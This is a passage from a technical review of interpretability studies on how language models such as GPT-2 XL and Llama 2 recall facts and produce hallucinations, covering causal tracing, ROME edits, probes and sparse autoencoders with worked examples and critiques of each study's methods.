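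The shifts in probability rarely changed BERT's choice between the two words. In the set of sentences with the largest drop, out of four reported, BERT chose the right word 100% of the time before the intervention and 94.8% afterwards. Edits to knowledge neurons for facts are also unreliable. Dai and colleagues changed the output weights of about four neurons to replace one answer with another, and the new answer ranked first in 34.4% of cases.

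Niu and colleagues argue that we can't read a change in probability as an amount of stored knowledge, since the rest of the model still determines the final output. This is good evidence against the idea that two to five neurons hold a fact, but weaker evidence against storage in MLPs generally, because BERT has nearly 37,000 MLP neurons. If a whole weight matrix works as one distributed memory, as Meng and colleagues propose, removing one or two neurons should leave most answers unchanged.

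### Tracing grammatical agreement

Niu and colleagues also applied causal tracing to grammar in GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", which should continue with "is". In the average traces for facts, MLPs acted early and attention late. This division was much less clear for subject-verb agreement, where MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, later than attention, which peaked at around layer 25. Determiner-noun agreement did not show the division either.

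The researchers take this to mean that the division of labour is less stable than Meng and colleagues thought. They add that many individual facts don't show this division either, and that even in the average for facts, MLPs have a weaker second effect in the late layers. But that average reproduced the early MLP peak. If grammatical agreement had produced the same peak, we could have dismissed it as something that happens whenever a model processes a subject. The difference between the averages therefore somewhat supports the view that the peak has to do with facts. It also counts somewhat against Niu and colleagues' suggestion that the model may handle facts and grammar by a single mechanism.

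### Symmetry and synonyms

Their other experiments tested whether an edit made with ROME behaves like knowledge. The symmetry test checked whether the edit also held in reverse. The researchers changed the answer to "The capital of Canada is" from "Ottawa" to "Rome", then prompted the model with "Rome is the capital of". The edit passed if "Canada" was more probable than "Italy". A second version edited the relation in the opposite direction. In the synonym test, they changed a person's field, for example Anaxagoras's from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model then preferred "linguist" to "philosopher" as his occupation.

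| Model | Edited relation | Success on the edited wording | Success on the further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | Synonym: 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of a country | 99.79% | Symmetry: 25.17% |
| GPT-2 XL | Country of a capital | 96.37% | Symmetry: 23.71% |
| Llama 2 7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonym: 58.36% |
| Llama 2 7B | Capital of a country | 100% | Symmetry: 33.64% |
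| Llama 2 7B | Country of a capital | 100% | Symmetry: 33.40% |

The symmetry test is strict, so the scores are less damning than they look. The edit made Rome the capital of Canada without changing Italy's capital, and a person who believed that Rome was the capital of both countries might well answer "Italy" too. The edited GPT-2 XL showed a clearer inconsistency when it named Rome as Canada's capital but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

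ROME's formula makes this kind of failure likely, because the reversed prompt gives the layer the key for "Rome" or "Ottawa" rather than the edited key for "Canada". A printed phone book has the same limitation. It contains the numbers, but it is sorted by name, so it is little help in finding out whose number you have. A model could also hold separate associations from Canada to Ottawa and from Ottawa to Canada, learned from sentences in both orders. Failure in one direction therefore doesn't show that the model holds nothing in the other.

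The synonym results are harder to explain this way, because the second prompt still names Anaxagoras and tests the association in the same direction. If the edit had encoded the fact that he worked in linguistics, the model should usually have produced "linguist". It did so in only a little over half the cases, so the inserted value often seems closer to a word than to an idea. This may be partly because ROME optimises the value to produce one particular word. An association learned from many differently worded sentences might be broader.

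In another example, the researchers edited the model to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". The model still answered "dentist" when the prompt said "tooth pain". The key changes here because the new prompt describes the subject in different words. In a further edit, the researchers made GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The model made the same error in another sentence about authors, but not in sentences about pilots. This suggests that ROME changed a link to "authors" but not the model's general use of plural verbs.

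Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which often make linguistic sense but do not amount to knowledge. This describes ROME's edits well, but the experiments don't establish that it describes what MLPs learn in training, because they examined only a small number of neurons, along with associations inserted by editing. A one-way association from "Canada" to "Ottawa" would explain most of their results. It would not be knowledge in their sense, but it would still carry information about Canada.

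### Four kinds of prediction

The Astrid Lindgren question is about answers from an unedited model. Saynova and colleagues built test sets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B that separate four kinds of prediction. They first asked whether the model was completing a fact, then whether it was confident, and then whether a superficial cue could explain the answer. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question.

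| Kind of prediction | How the researchers selected it | Prompt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a name or number | Benjamin later joined a number of | other |
| Guesswork | Little-known subject; prediction in the top three for only one wording | Joseph Clay was originally from | Ohio |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subject; confident prediction with one kind of cue | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of | Japan |
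| Exact fact recall | Well-known subject; confident and correct prediction with no detected cue | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore |

They tested for three cues. The answer might repeat part of the subject's name. The name might suggest the answer, which they checked by asking the model where that name is common. Or the rest of the prompt might suggest it, which they checked by replacing the subject with a word such as "he" or "it". They used views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether a model had memorised a fact.

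The name test can't always distinguish knowledge from the use of a cue. A model that has learned that Astrid Lindgren was Swedish may also answer that her name is common in Sweden. The researchers would then exclude her from the exact recall set, and she couldn't be in the heuristics recall set either, because it contains only invented subjects. They acknowledge that their filters miss some cues and show only that a model *could* have used the ones they catch. Both sets therefore contain relatively clear cases, and many ordinary answers belong in neither.

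### Where the middle-layer pattern appears

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 examples of each kind. They divided the effect of restoring a vector by the total drop in probability that the noise caused. In the earlier "Seattle" example, restoring one vector recovered 30 of the 50 percentage points lost, which gives a normalised effect of 0.6. An answer that falls from 2% to 1% and recovers to 1.6% also has an effect of 0.6. This keeps the most probable answers from dominating the average. They also repeated the attention knockout experiments of Geva and colleagues. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL.

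| Kind of prediction | Middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token | Late layers at the last position | Largest loss when the last position can't attend to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Clear peak | Small peak | 80% |
| Heuristics recall | No clear peak | No clear peak | Little or none |
| Guesswork | No clear peak | Strong effect | 40% |
| Generic language modelling | No important role | Strong effect | 7% |

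Only exact recall clearly showed the pattern that Meng and colleagues had described. Tracing both Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions. Heuristic predictions lacked its peak even though the model gave them consistently across wordings, so consistency alone does not produce the pattern. This is better evidence for a link with recall than the original traces, because Meng and colleagues did not separate out guesses or heuristic answers for comparison.

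The comparison leaves other explanations open. The subjects are relatively well known in the exact-recall set, obscure in the guesswork set and nonexistent in the heuristics set, so the peak might reflect a familiar name, whether or not the model recalls the fact. Exact-recall predictions are also all correct and tend to have higher probabilities. When the researchers used low-probability predictions instead, the last position became more important, which suggests that confidence affects the traces even within a category. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL is also narrow, with 1,322 examples based on only 191 facts.

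A single trace is not a reliable test for recall either. The researchers trained a small neural network to identify the kind of prediction from its trace. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for random guessing. For GPT-2 XL, it correctly identified 180 of 250 exact-recall examples but mistook 52 for heuristics.

### Studies that mix recall with guesses

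To test a mixed dataset, Saynova and colleagues combined 330 examples of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average trace again peaked in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, although 67% of the examples were heuristics or guesswork, and neither group clearly showed that peak on its own.

Averaging can easily have this effect. Suppose restoring the MLP outputs recovers 20 percentage points for each recalled fact and 2 points for every other answer. If a third of the examples are recalled facts, the average is 8 points. No example has an effect of that size, although the average looks like a moderate effect in all of them.

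The researchers found this mixture in 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and that earlier studies had used to explain factual recall. They detected possible cues in 510 prompts, and about 365 had subjects so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorised the fact. The two groups overlap, leaving about 478 prompts with a better-known subject and no detected cue. In some of the others, the wording alone suggests the answer. GPT-2 XL can complete "expertise is in the field of quantum" with "physics" without recalling anything about the scientist. Eight prompts contain the word "not", so the answer counted as correct makes the sentence false, as in "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the French".

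These problems undermine the early tracing results less than they might seem to, because the MLP peak was clearest among the examples most likely to involve recall. Guesses and heuristics probably diluted it. Still, a peak in the average doesn't necessarily describe every correct answer. Geva and colleagues' results may also combine different processes. When Saynova and colleagues blocked the words outside the subject, the answer lost 15% to 45% of its probability for exact recall, depending on the words blocked, and 50% for guesswork. The earlier figure of up to 45% may therefore average over both.

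Mixed data may also help explain why Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between tracing and editing. They too used CounterFact statements that the model completed correctly, and if the model guessed some of those answers, there was no stored fact for tracing to find. But guessing can't explain why edits succeeded at nearly every layer.

Researchers still use CounterFact for tracing. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that select among several alternative MLPs in each layer. One of its examples is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the right answer and "Milan" as the alternative. A model could get this right by copying the first word of the subject. The study's filter wouldn't remove this example. It keeps only prompts where noise on the subject changes the result enough, which should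 exclude prompts whose other words reveal the answer, but here the noise also hides "Virginia".

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found the early MLP peak in the average traces of all four models it tested, including LLaDA and Dream. A mix of recalled and other answers can produce the same average, so the peak alone doesn't show how many answers were recalled. To separate recall from familiarity with a name, researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers about subjects equally familiar to the model.

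## Wrong answers about familiar subjects

Two studies come close to comparing right and wrong answers about subjects the model has learned something about. Both sort errors by what happens inside the model, but they use different tests, so their categories do not match.

### When the right answer was available

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, start from the account of enrichment and extraction and assume that a model answers falsely when either step fails. They took about 80,000 prompts, each with a single right answer, from ParaRel, a collection of factual statements in several wordings, and ran them on Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They counted an answer as wrong if the model's most probable capitalised token did not begin the recorded answer. They excluded prompts for which none of the model's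 top 50 tokens was capitalised.

For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to each MLP's output at the last subject token and noted the best rank that the right answer reached in any layer. If it reached the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens in Llama 2, 502 in the other two models), they inferred that the MLPs had supplied the right answer but attention had failed to select it, and classified the error as an extraction failure. Otherwise, they classified it as an enrichment failure.

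| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment failures, share of wrong answers | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures, share of wrong answers | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

By this measure, Llama 2's MLPs had supplied the right answer in more than three quarters of the cases the model got wrong. Most correctly answered prompts also pass the 1% test, which is some evidence that it measures enrichment. But the test is lenient, because it counts only the right answer's best rank across 28 or 32 layers. If the answer's rank in each layer were random, it would still reach the top 1% in at least one of 32 layers more than a quarter of the time (1 − 0.99³² is about 0.275). Real ranks are not random, but a common word could pass the test for almost any subject.

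The test may also miss associations that the model could have used. Geva and colleagues found that correct answers had an average rank of about 1,000, well outside the top 502, although they measured this in the subject's whole vector and not in single MLP outputs. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. The percentages are therefore rough estimates.

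Some of the answers counted as wrong may be true. The paper illustrates extraction failures with the statement that the novelist Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia. This is true, since he was born in Saint Petersburg, but the dataset presumably records only the city. The MLPs might well supply the city in such cases, so these answers would inflate the share of extraction failures.

If the labels are right, extraction failures share the enrichment step with correct answers and differ from them later. Yu and colleagues call the components responsible "broken", but that may be the wrong word. If attention always passes on the attribute with the strongest signal, it could work the same way in both cases and give a false answer only because the false association is stronger.

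### Moving activations between true and false runs

The logit lens can't show which activations cause an error, so Yu and colleagues also used a form of causal tracing. Take a prompt for which the model prefers a false object o′ to the true object o. They measure this preference by

y = log (p(o′) / p(o))

which is positive when the false answer is more probable. They describe three runs:

1. In the original run, the model prefers the false answer, and the researchers save its activations.
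2. In the noisy run, they add noise to the subject's token vectors and keep only the noise samples that make the model prefer the true answer. The preference is now y′.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation from the original run. The preference is now y″.

The formulas in the paper don't match its prose. It keeps noise samples with y′ < 1, but the true answer is more probable than the false one only when y′ < 0. At y′ = 0.9, the false answer is still about 2.5 times as probable. The paper also defines an activation's effect as y″ − y, which it describes as the fall in hallucination when a state from a truthful run replaces one from the false run. But the third run does the opposite, putting a state from the false run into the noisy one.

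Suppose that y is 2, y′ is −1 and y″ is 0.5. Restoring the activation raised the preference for the false answer by y″ − y′ = 1.5, which is a sensible measure of its effect, but the printed formula gives −1.5. If restoring the activation had no effect, y″ would equal y′ and the formula would give −3 rather than 0. The published effects run from zero upwards, so they probably come from a consistent version of the formula, but it isn't clear from the paper which one.

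The results match the two labels. In enrichment failures, the largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the last subject token, while in extraction failures they came from upper-layer attention at the last position. This is better evidence for two kinds of error than the logit lens alone, because the researchers hadn't used these effects to sort the errors.

However, a noisy run that favours the true answer isn't necessarily recalling the fact successfully. Noise hides information about the subject, so it may only weaken a false association until the true answer is more likely than the false one. It is also unclear why the lower MLPs' outputs would push the model towards a particular wrong answer in enrichment failures if those MLPs had only failed to supply the right one. They may have contributed a false association or lowered the score of the true answer. The measure can't distinguish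 these possibilities because it is a ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

Another comparison suggests that enrichment failures involve more than missing knowledge. The researchers measured how strongly the subject was associated with each object by calculating the inner product of their input vectors. In both kinds of failure, the false object had the stronger association.

| | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
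|---|---|---|
| Subject and true object | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Subject and false object | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise samples after which the model still preferred the false answer | 86% | 45% |

The last row fits the idea that the true answer was nearly chosen in extraction failures, where noise could more easily change the outcome. The paper's claim about confidence is less secure. The paper describes models as less certain in enrichment failures, but the average entropy in its table is lower for these failures (4.54 against 4.76), which would mean greater certainty.

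Yu and colleagues then trained the models to perform both steps better. For each question that a model had got wrong, they used

loss = ordinary loss − λ [Σ log p_m(o) + Σ log (p_a(o) / p_a(o′))]

where p_m and p_a are the probabilities that the logit lens reads from MLP and attention outputs in chosen layers, and λ sets the weight of the new terms. The MLP term rewards outputs that favour the true answer, and the attention term rewards outputs that favour it over the false one.

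Llama 2 then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It kept 95.5% of its originally correct answers, compared with 82.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method also did best on the reworded questions for Pythia and GPT-J.

These gains don't confirm the diagnosis, because training on the right answers can correct errors whatever their cause. Similarly, an edit with ROME can succeed in a layer that never held the fact. A better test would use the MLP term alone on enrichment failures and the attention term alone on extraction failures, then swap the two terms.

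### When the wrong answer depended on the subject

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by whether the wrong answer relied on the subject. Their prompts ask for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, as in "The name of the father of [subject] is". They excluded relations whose answers can vary in precision, such as a city or a country, and relations that a model can often guess from superficial patterns. They took these criteria largely from Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues' (2025) paper on hidden factual knowledge in language models, *Inside-Out*.

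These choices avoid the Nabokov problem but leave out birthplaces such as Obama's. The relation also comes before the subject in these prompts, so the vector at the last subject token can already depend on the relation.

To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from later positions to the subject and measured how much the model's output changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The cut-off was the average divergence over all correct answers. A wrong answer with a divergence above the cut-off counts as an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer as unassociated.

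| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations thus made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's. The researchers then intervened on each group at different layers by corrupting the subject's vectors, blocking attention from the last position to the subject in five layers at a time, and corrupting the vector at the last position. In both models, associated hallucinations and correct answers responded similarly and in similar layers, while unassociated hallucinations depended much less on the subject.

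Other measurements showed the same division. In Llama, the subject's vectors were about as long on average for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but up to about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations in layers 10 to 15. By layer 25, the vectors at the last position had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of about 0.2 among both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated ones. When little information arrives from the subject, the vector at the last position depends mostly on the wording of the prompt, which is the same for many subjects.

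The result most relevant to MLP weights concerns how well a subject's neuron activations match the matrix W_proj. The researchers calculated

overlap = ‖VVᵀx‖² / ‖x‖²

where x is the vector of neuron activations and the columns of V are the directions to which W_proj responds most strongly. If x is (3, 4) and V contains only the direction (1, 0), the overlap is 9/25, or 0.36. A low overlap leads to a smaller MLP output. At the layer where the norms differed most, subjects of unassociated hallucinations had a lower overlap than subjects of associated ones in both models.

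Cheang and colleagues infer that training gave the models adequate representations of the subjects in the correct and associated groups. That seems reasonable, but a model could learn to represent a person without storing the name of that person's father. The models gave false answers about many of the subjects that their MLPs responded to strongly.

### What the sorting builds in

Associated hallucinations resemble correct answers partly because of how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They selected associated hallucinations for their dependence on attention to the subject, so blocking this attention naturally has a large effect on them. The researchers acknowledge this and offer the interventions on the subject's vectors and the last position as independent support.

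Those interventions weren't used to assign the labels, but the one on the subject's vectors isn't fully independent of the labels. Information about the subject can reach the last position only through attention, so an answer that changes a lot when this route is blocked will also tend to change a lot when the subject's vectors are corrupted. The labels don't determine which layers matter, how long the subject's vectors are or how well they match the MLP weights, so similarities in these measures are stronger evidence.

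The cut-off also treats right and wrong answers differently. Suppose that blocking attention gives these divergences:

| Answers | Divergences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, above the cut-off of 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, below the cut-off | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |

In this example, the associated hallucinations depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does because the researchers included only wrong answers above that average. They applied no such cutoff to the correct answers, two of which would have counted as unassociated if they had been wrong. One unassociated hallucination has a divergence of 0.3, the same as one of the correct answers.

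Applying the same cut-off to correct answers would make the comparison fairer. It would also test the researchers' main claim, that internal states reflect whether a model draws on learned associations, not whether its answer is true. If they are right, correct answers that depend little on the subject should resemble unassociated hallucinations.

A wrong answer can also depend on the subject's name without depending on anything the model has learned about the person. For example, a model asked to name someone's father might give a Japanese name whenever the person's own name sounds Japanese. The model would be using one of the heuristics that Saynova and colleagues describe, but its answer could still pass the cut-off and count as an associated hallucination.

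The popularity of the subjects suggests that such guesses are not the main explanation. Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, and Llama's answers differed greatly between the lowest and highest groups.

| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |

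If associated hallucinations came mainly from guesses based on names, we would expect more than 1% of them among obscure people, whose names offer the same clues. It seems more likely that a model needs to have learned something about a person before it can make this error. Even so, unassociated hallucinations, which don't draw on what the model has learned about the person, were more than twice as common as associated ones among the most popular subjects.

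These results suggest that associated hallucinations involve the same components and much the same sequence of steps as correct answers. They don't show that the two rely on the same learned associations. To test this, researchers could look for cases where one association produces both a right and a wrong answer. For example, if a model named a man's wife both when asked for his wife and when asked for his mother, the two answers would probably rely on the same association.

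### Detecting errors and training models to refuse

If associated hallucinations resemble correct answers internally, they should be hard to detect from a model's activations. Cheang and colleagues trained and tested separate probes for the two kinds of hallucination, each on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They also tried two measures that don't require activations, the probability of the answer and the subject's page views. The table gives the AUROC scores for Llama.

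| What the detector uses | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The results for Mistral show the same contrast, although two tables in the paper give different values for some of them. The probes score high on unassociated hallucinations, but page views alone reach 0.87 (last row), so much of what the probes detect may be that the subject is obscure.

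Page views don't help distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers, so this is close to a comparison of right and wrong answers about equally familiar subjects. The best probe still scores above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. It may be detecting something related to truth, but it may also be detecting which relation the prompt asks about. If questions about fathers are more common among the wrong answers and questions about birth dates among the right ones, a probe could score above 0.5 by recognising the relation.

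A score of 0.69 has limited practical use. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe at the last position caught 60% of associated hallucinations but also flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87% and flagged 7.5% of correct answers. Checking whether a model gives consistent answers across five sampled responses per prompt also worked poorly for associated hallucinations, scoring 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones.

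The researchers then tried refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions that it would answer wrongly. They trained one version of Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, and another to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated ones. They also trained both versions to give Llama's original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They then tested both on 200 new examples of each kind.

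| Training examples for refusal | Refused unassociated | Refused associated | Refused correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | Not given in the text |

In the first row, the model refused questions that had led to associated hallucinations about as often as questions it could answer correctly. This behaviour is evidence that it doesn't readily separate the two groups, even though it can learn to refuse when its answer has little connection to the subject. But the training used only 1,000 errors and a single pass through the data, so the 33% is not an upper limit on what a model could learn.

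The probes and the refusals both provide evidence on whether a model's internal states during hallucination can be told apart from those during factual recall. By that test, they support an approximately shared mechanism for associated hallucinations and are evidence against one for unassociated hallucinations.

### One error, two labels

The two studies might seem to describe the same division, with enrichment failures as cases of ignorance and extraction failures as cases of a misleading association. But Yu and colleagues look for traces of the true answer, while Cheang and colleagues measure how much the false answer depends on the subject. These can vary separately, which gives four combinations:

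| True answer in the MLP outputs | False answer depends strongly on the subject | Label in Yu and colleagues | Label in Cheang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Yes | Enrichment failure | Associated hallucination |
| Present | Yes | Extraction failure | Associated hallucination |
| Absent | No | Enrichment failure | Unassociated hallucination |
| Present | No | Extraction failure | Unassociated hallucination |

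Suppose a model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago but none between Obama and Honolulu. If it gives Chicago as his birthplace, the error is an enrichment failure, because the true answer doesn't appear in the MLP outputs. It is also an associated hallucination, because the answer depends strongly on his name. Although enrichment didn't supply "Honolulu", the MLPs may have added "Chicago" in exactly the way they add true attributes.

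The percentages from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly. Extraction failures made up 78% of the errors in Llama 2 7B, and associated hallucinations made up 16% of the errors in Llama 3 8B. The studies also used different models and questions, but the two figures could differ even with the same model and prompts.

When a model has not learned the true answer, its error may still come from the same mechanism as correct recall, because the model can use a false association whether or not it has also learned the true one. Researchers could apply both tests to the same errors to find out how often each combination occurs.

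### Competing associations

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to parts of the prompt that are strongly associated with the wrong answer. These parts, called subsequences, keep the order of the words but may skip some. In one example, the model has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". It answers Elton John, who was born in England, instead of Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

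They define the association between a subsequence s and an output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the output, given s in the prompt) / P(o in the output)]

If an answer appears in 1% of outputs overall but in 8% of those where the prompt contains s, the association is log 8, or about 2.1. Under the assumption that the subsequences act independently, the associations add up:

log P(o, given the prompt) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s)

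We can apply this to Obama's birthplace with invented numbers. Suppose that Chicago and Honolulu are equally likely before we consider the prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Association with Chicago | Association with Honolulu |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 3 | 1 |
| Obama … born | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3 | 2.5 |

Chicago is then about 1.6 times as probable as Honolulu. If further training raised the second link to Honolulu from 1.5 to 2.5, Honolulu would be more probable by the same factor, although the link to Chicago would be unchanged. On this account, one association can contribute to both right and wrong answers. The independence assumption is unrealistic here because the two parts of the prompt overlap. Sun and colleagues present this part of their argument as intuition, not a rigorous proof.

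In one typical case, the strongest association with the false answer is much greater than the strongest association with the true one, and the model is confidently wrong. In the other, both associations are close to zero, and chance largely decides the answer. These cases resemble associated and unassociated hallucinations, except that the triggers here can be any part of the prompt, not only the subject.

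The account also gives a reason why false associations might be stronger. In a simplified model of training, the researchers derive a limit on how strongly each association can influence the weight updates. The limit is proportional to

P(s) × |average predicted probability of o − actual frequency of o after s|

where P(s) is the share of training examples that contain s. Even if the model's prediction is badly wrong for a rare subsequence, the first factor keeps the update small. A common but misleading link can therefore become strong while the model barely learns a rare, true one.

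To test the idea, Sun and colleagues searched each prompt for the subsequence most likely to reproduce a hallucination when the rest of the prompt changed. When they kept half of the tokens, the same hallucination returned in 46.5% of cases for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best rival method. For Olmo 7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. In one case, GPT-4o described a well-known paper on the Adam optimisation method when given the web address of a different paper, and it still did so when fragments of the address appeared among random words.

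Olmo's training data is public, so the researchers could check how often training documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. This frequency correlated with how reliably the trigger reproduced the hallucination (ρ = 0.72). This correlation is good evidence that false answers follow patterns in the training data. But it covers only false associations, so it doesn't directly test whether they outweighed true ones.

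These results come closest in this section to showing a shared learned association, but they provide little evidence about MLPs. Sun and colleagues' published abstract places the associations in fully connected layers, which would usually mean MLPs. In the derivation, however, the matrix that links subsequences to outputs is the output-value matrix of an attention block. The derivation shows that a transformer could represent associations this way, but a trained model might store them elsewhere.

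### Evidence for internal signals of correctness

Other researchers have found that activations do help to predict errors. Cheang and colleagues cite one such study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), and follow its approach for the probe at the last position. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such probes are among the most effective ways to estimate a model's uncertainty on questions like those used in training, but perform poorly on other kinds of data.

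A high score on a mixed set of errors is compatible with poor detection of associated hallucinations. For any one probe, the AUROC on a mixture is the weighted average of its scores on the parts. Suppose a single probe scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.93 on unassociated ones, as the two separate probes did. With the mix of errors found in Llama 3 8B, its overall score would be

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

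Such a probe would seem to detect falsehood well, but it would mostly detect answers that have little to do with the subject. If the probes had learned a signal that only sometimes goes with falsehood, that would also explain their poor performance on new kinds of data. Still, Cheang and colleagues' scores above 0.5 may reflect some real information about correctness, and their four relations are a narrow basis for ruling it out elsewhere.

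Teplica and colleagues asked whether a model's confidence comes from the same components as its answer. They trained a probe on the last layer's activations to predict how many of 32 sampled answers to a question would be right. They then intervened on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and compared the effects on the answer and on the probe. If the two rely on the same components, restoring a state in causal tracing should repair both by the same proportion:

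(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Here m is the probability of the right answer and p is the probe's output. If restoring a vector brings back half of the lost probability, for example, it should also bring back half of the lost confidence. On 100 questions from CounterFact, this prediction usually accounted for more than 60% of the variation between locations. When the researchers removed one attention block or MLP at a time, using other datasets, the size of the effect on the probe predicted the effect on accuracy less well, accounting for a median of 33% of the variation. It still predicted better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

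This is evidence that the same components contribute to both an answer and the model's confidence in it, but it does not compare right answers with wrong ones. Some overlap is also expected because the probe and the unembedding both read the model's final state, so an intervention that removes the subject will usually disturb both.

The cases most relevant to associated hallucinations are those where a model is confident and wrong. Teplica and colleagues left these out of the causal tracing analysis because the model gave the right answer almost no probability, so they couldn't look for the components behind it. Based on cases they inspected, they suggest that the probe may then follow the path that leads to the model's wrong answer. If so, the confidence signal would come from the process that produces the error, which would help explain why it doesn't warn of the error.

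More recent evidence suggests that hallucinations do have a distinct internal pattern. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, group features from sparse autoencoders into 270 clusters that respond to similar tasks. They then compare which clusters are active in normal and faulty responses, and how that activity is coordinated. They report that hallucination, bias, failure to refuse and sycophancy each go with distinct disruptions. This counts against the general claim that true and false answers have indistinguishable internal states, but less against the narrower claim about associated hallucinations. If most of the false answers in a comparison are unassociated, the average will show a difference even if associated hallucinations look almost the same as correct answers.

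## Invented and unfamiliar subjects

A model with no birthplace to recall for Brenda Johnston can still complete a sentence about where she was born. A fact can be missing in at least four ways, and each leaves the model with different information to work from.

| What is missing | Example | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned little about a real person | The player Leo Barnhorst | Traces of training text, the name, the prompt |
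| The person does not exist | An invented player called Wilson Brown | The name and the prompt |
| The name is invented but resembles a famous one | "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" | Possibly associations of the famous name |
| The person is well known, but the requested item does not exist | A paper that Andrej Karpathy never wrote | Everything the model associates with the person |

The last kind overlaps with ordinary error. Karpathy is an AI researcher who has written papers, so a question about them has true answers. If a model credits him with somebody else's paper, only the attribution is false.

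### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They mainly studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation x, it computes

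a(x) = JumpReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)

SAE(x) = a(x)W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets entries below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The entries of a(x) are the latents, and each row of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the latents that are not zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

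Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could use the first two directions with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or the third alone with strength 2. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second option has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses only one latent. Researchers hope that directions that reduce the number of latents needed correspond to features the model uses. To interpret a latent, they look at the text that activates it.

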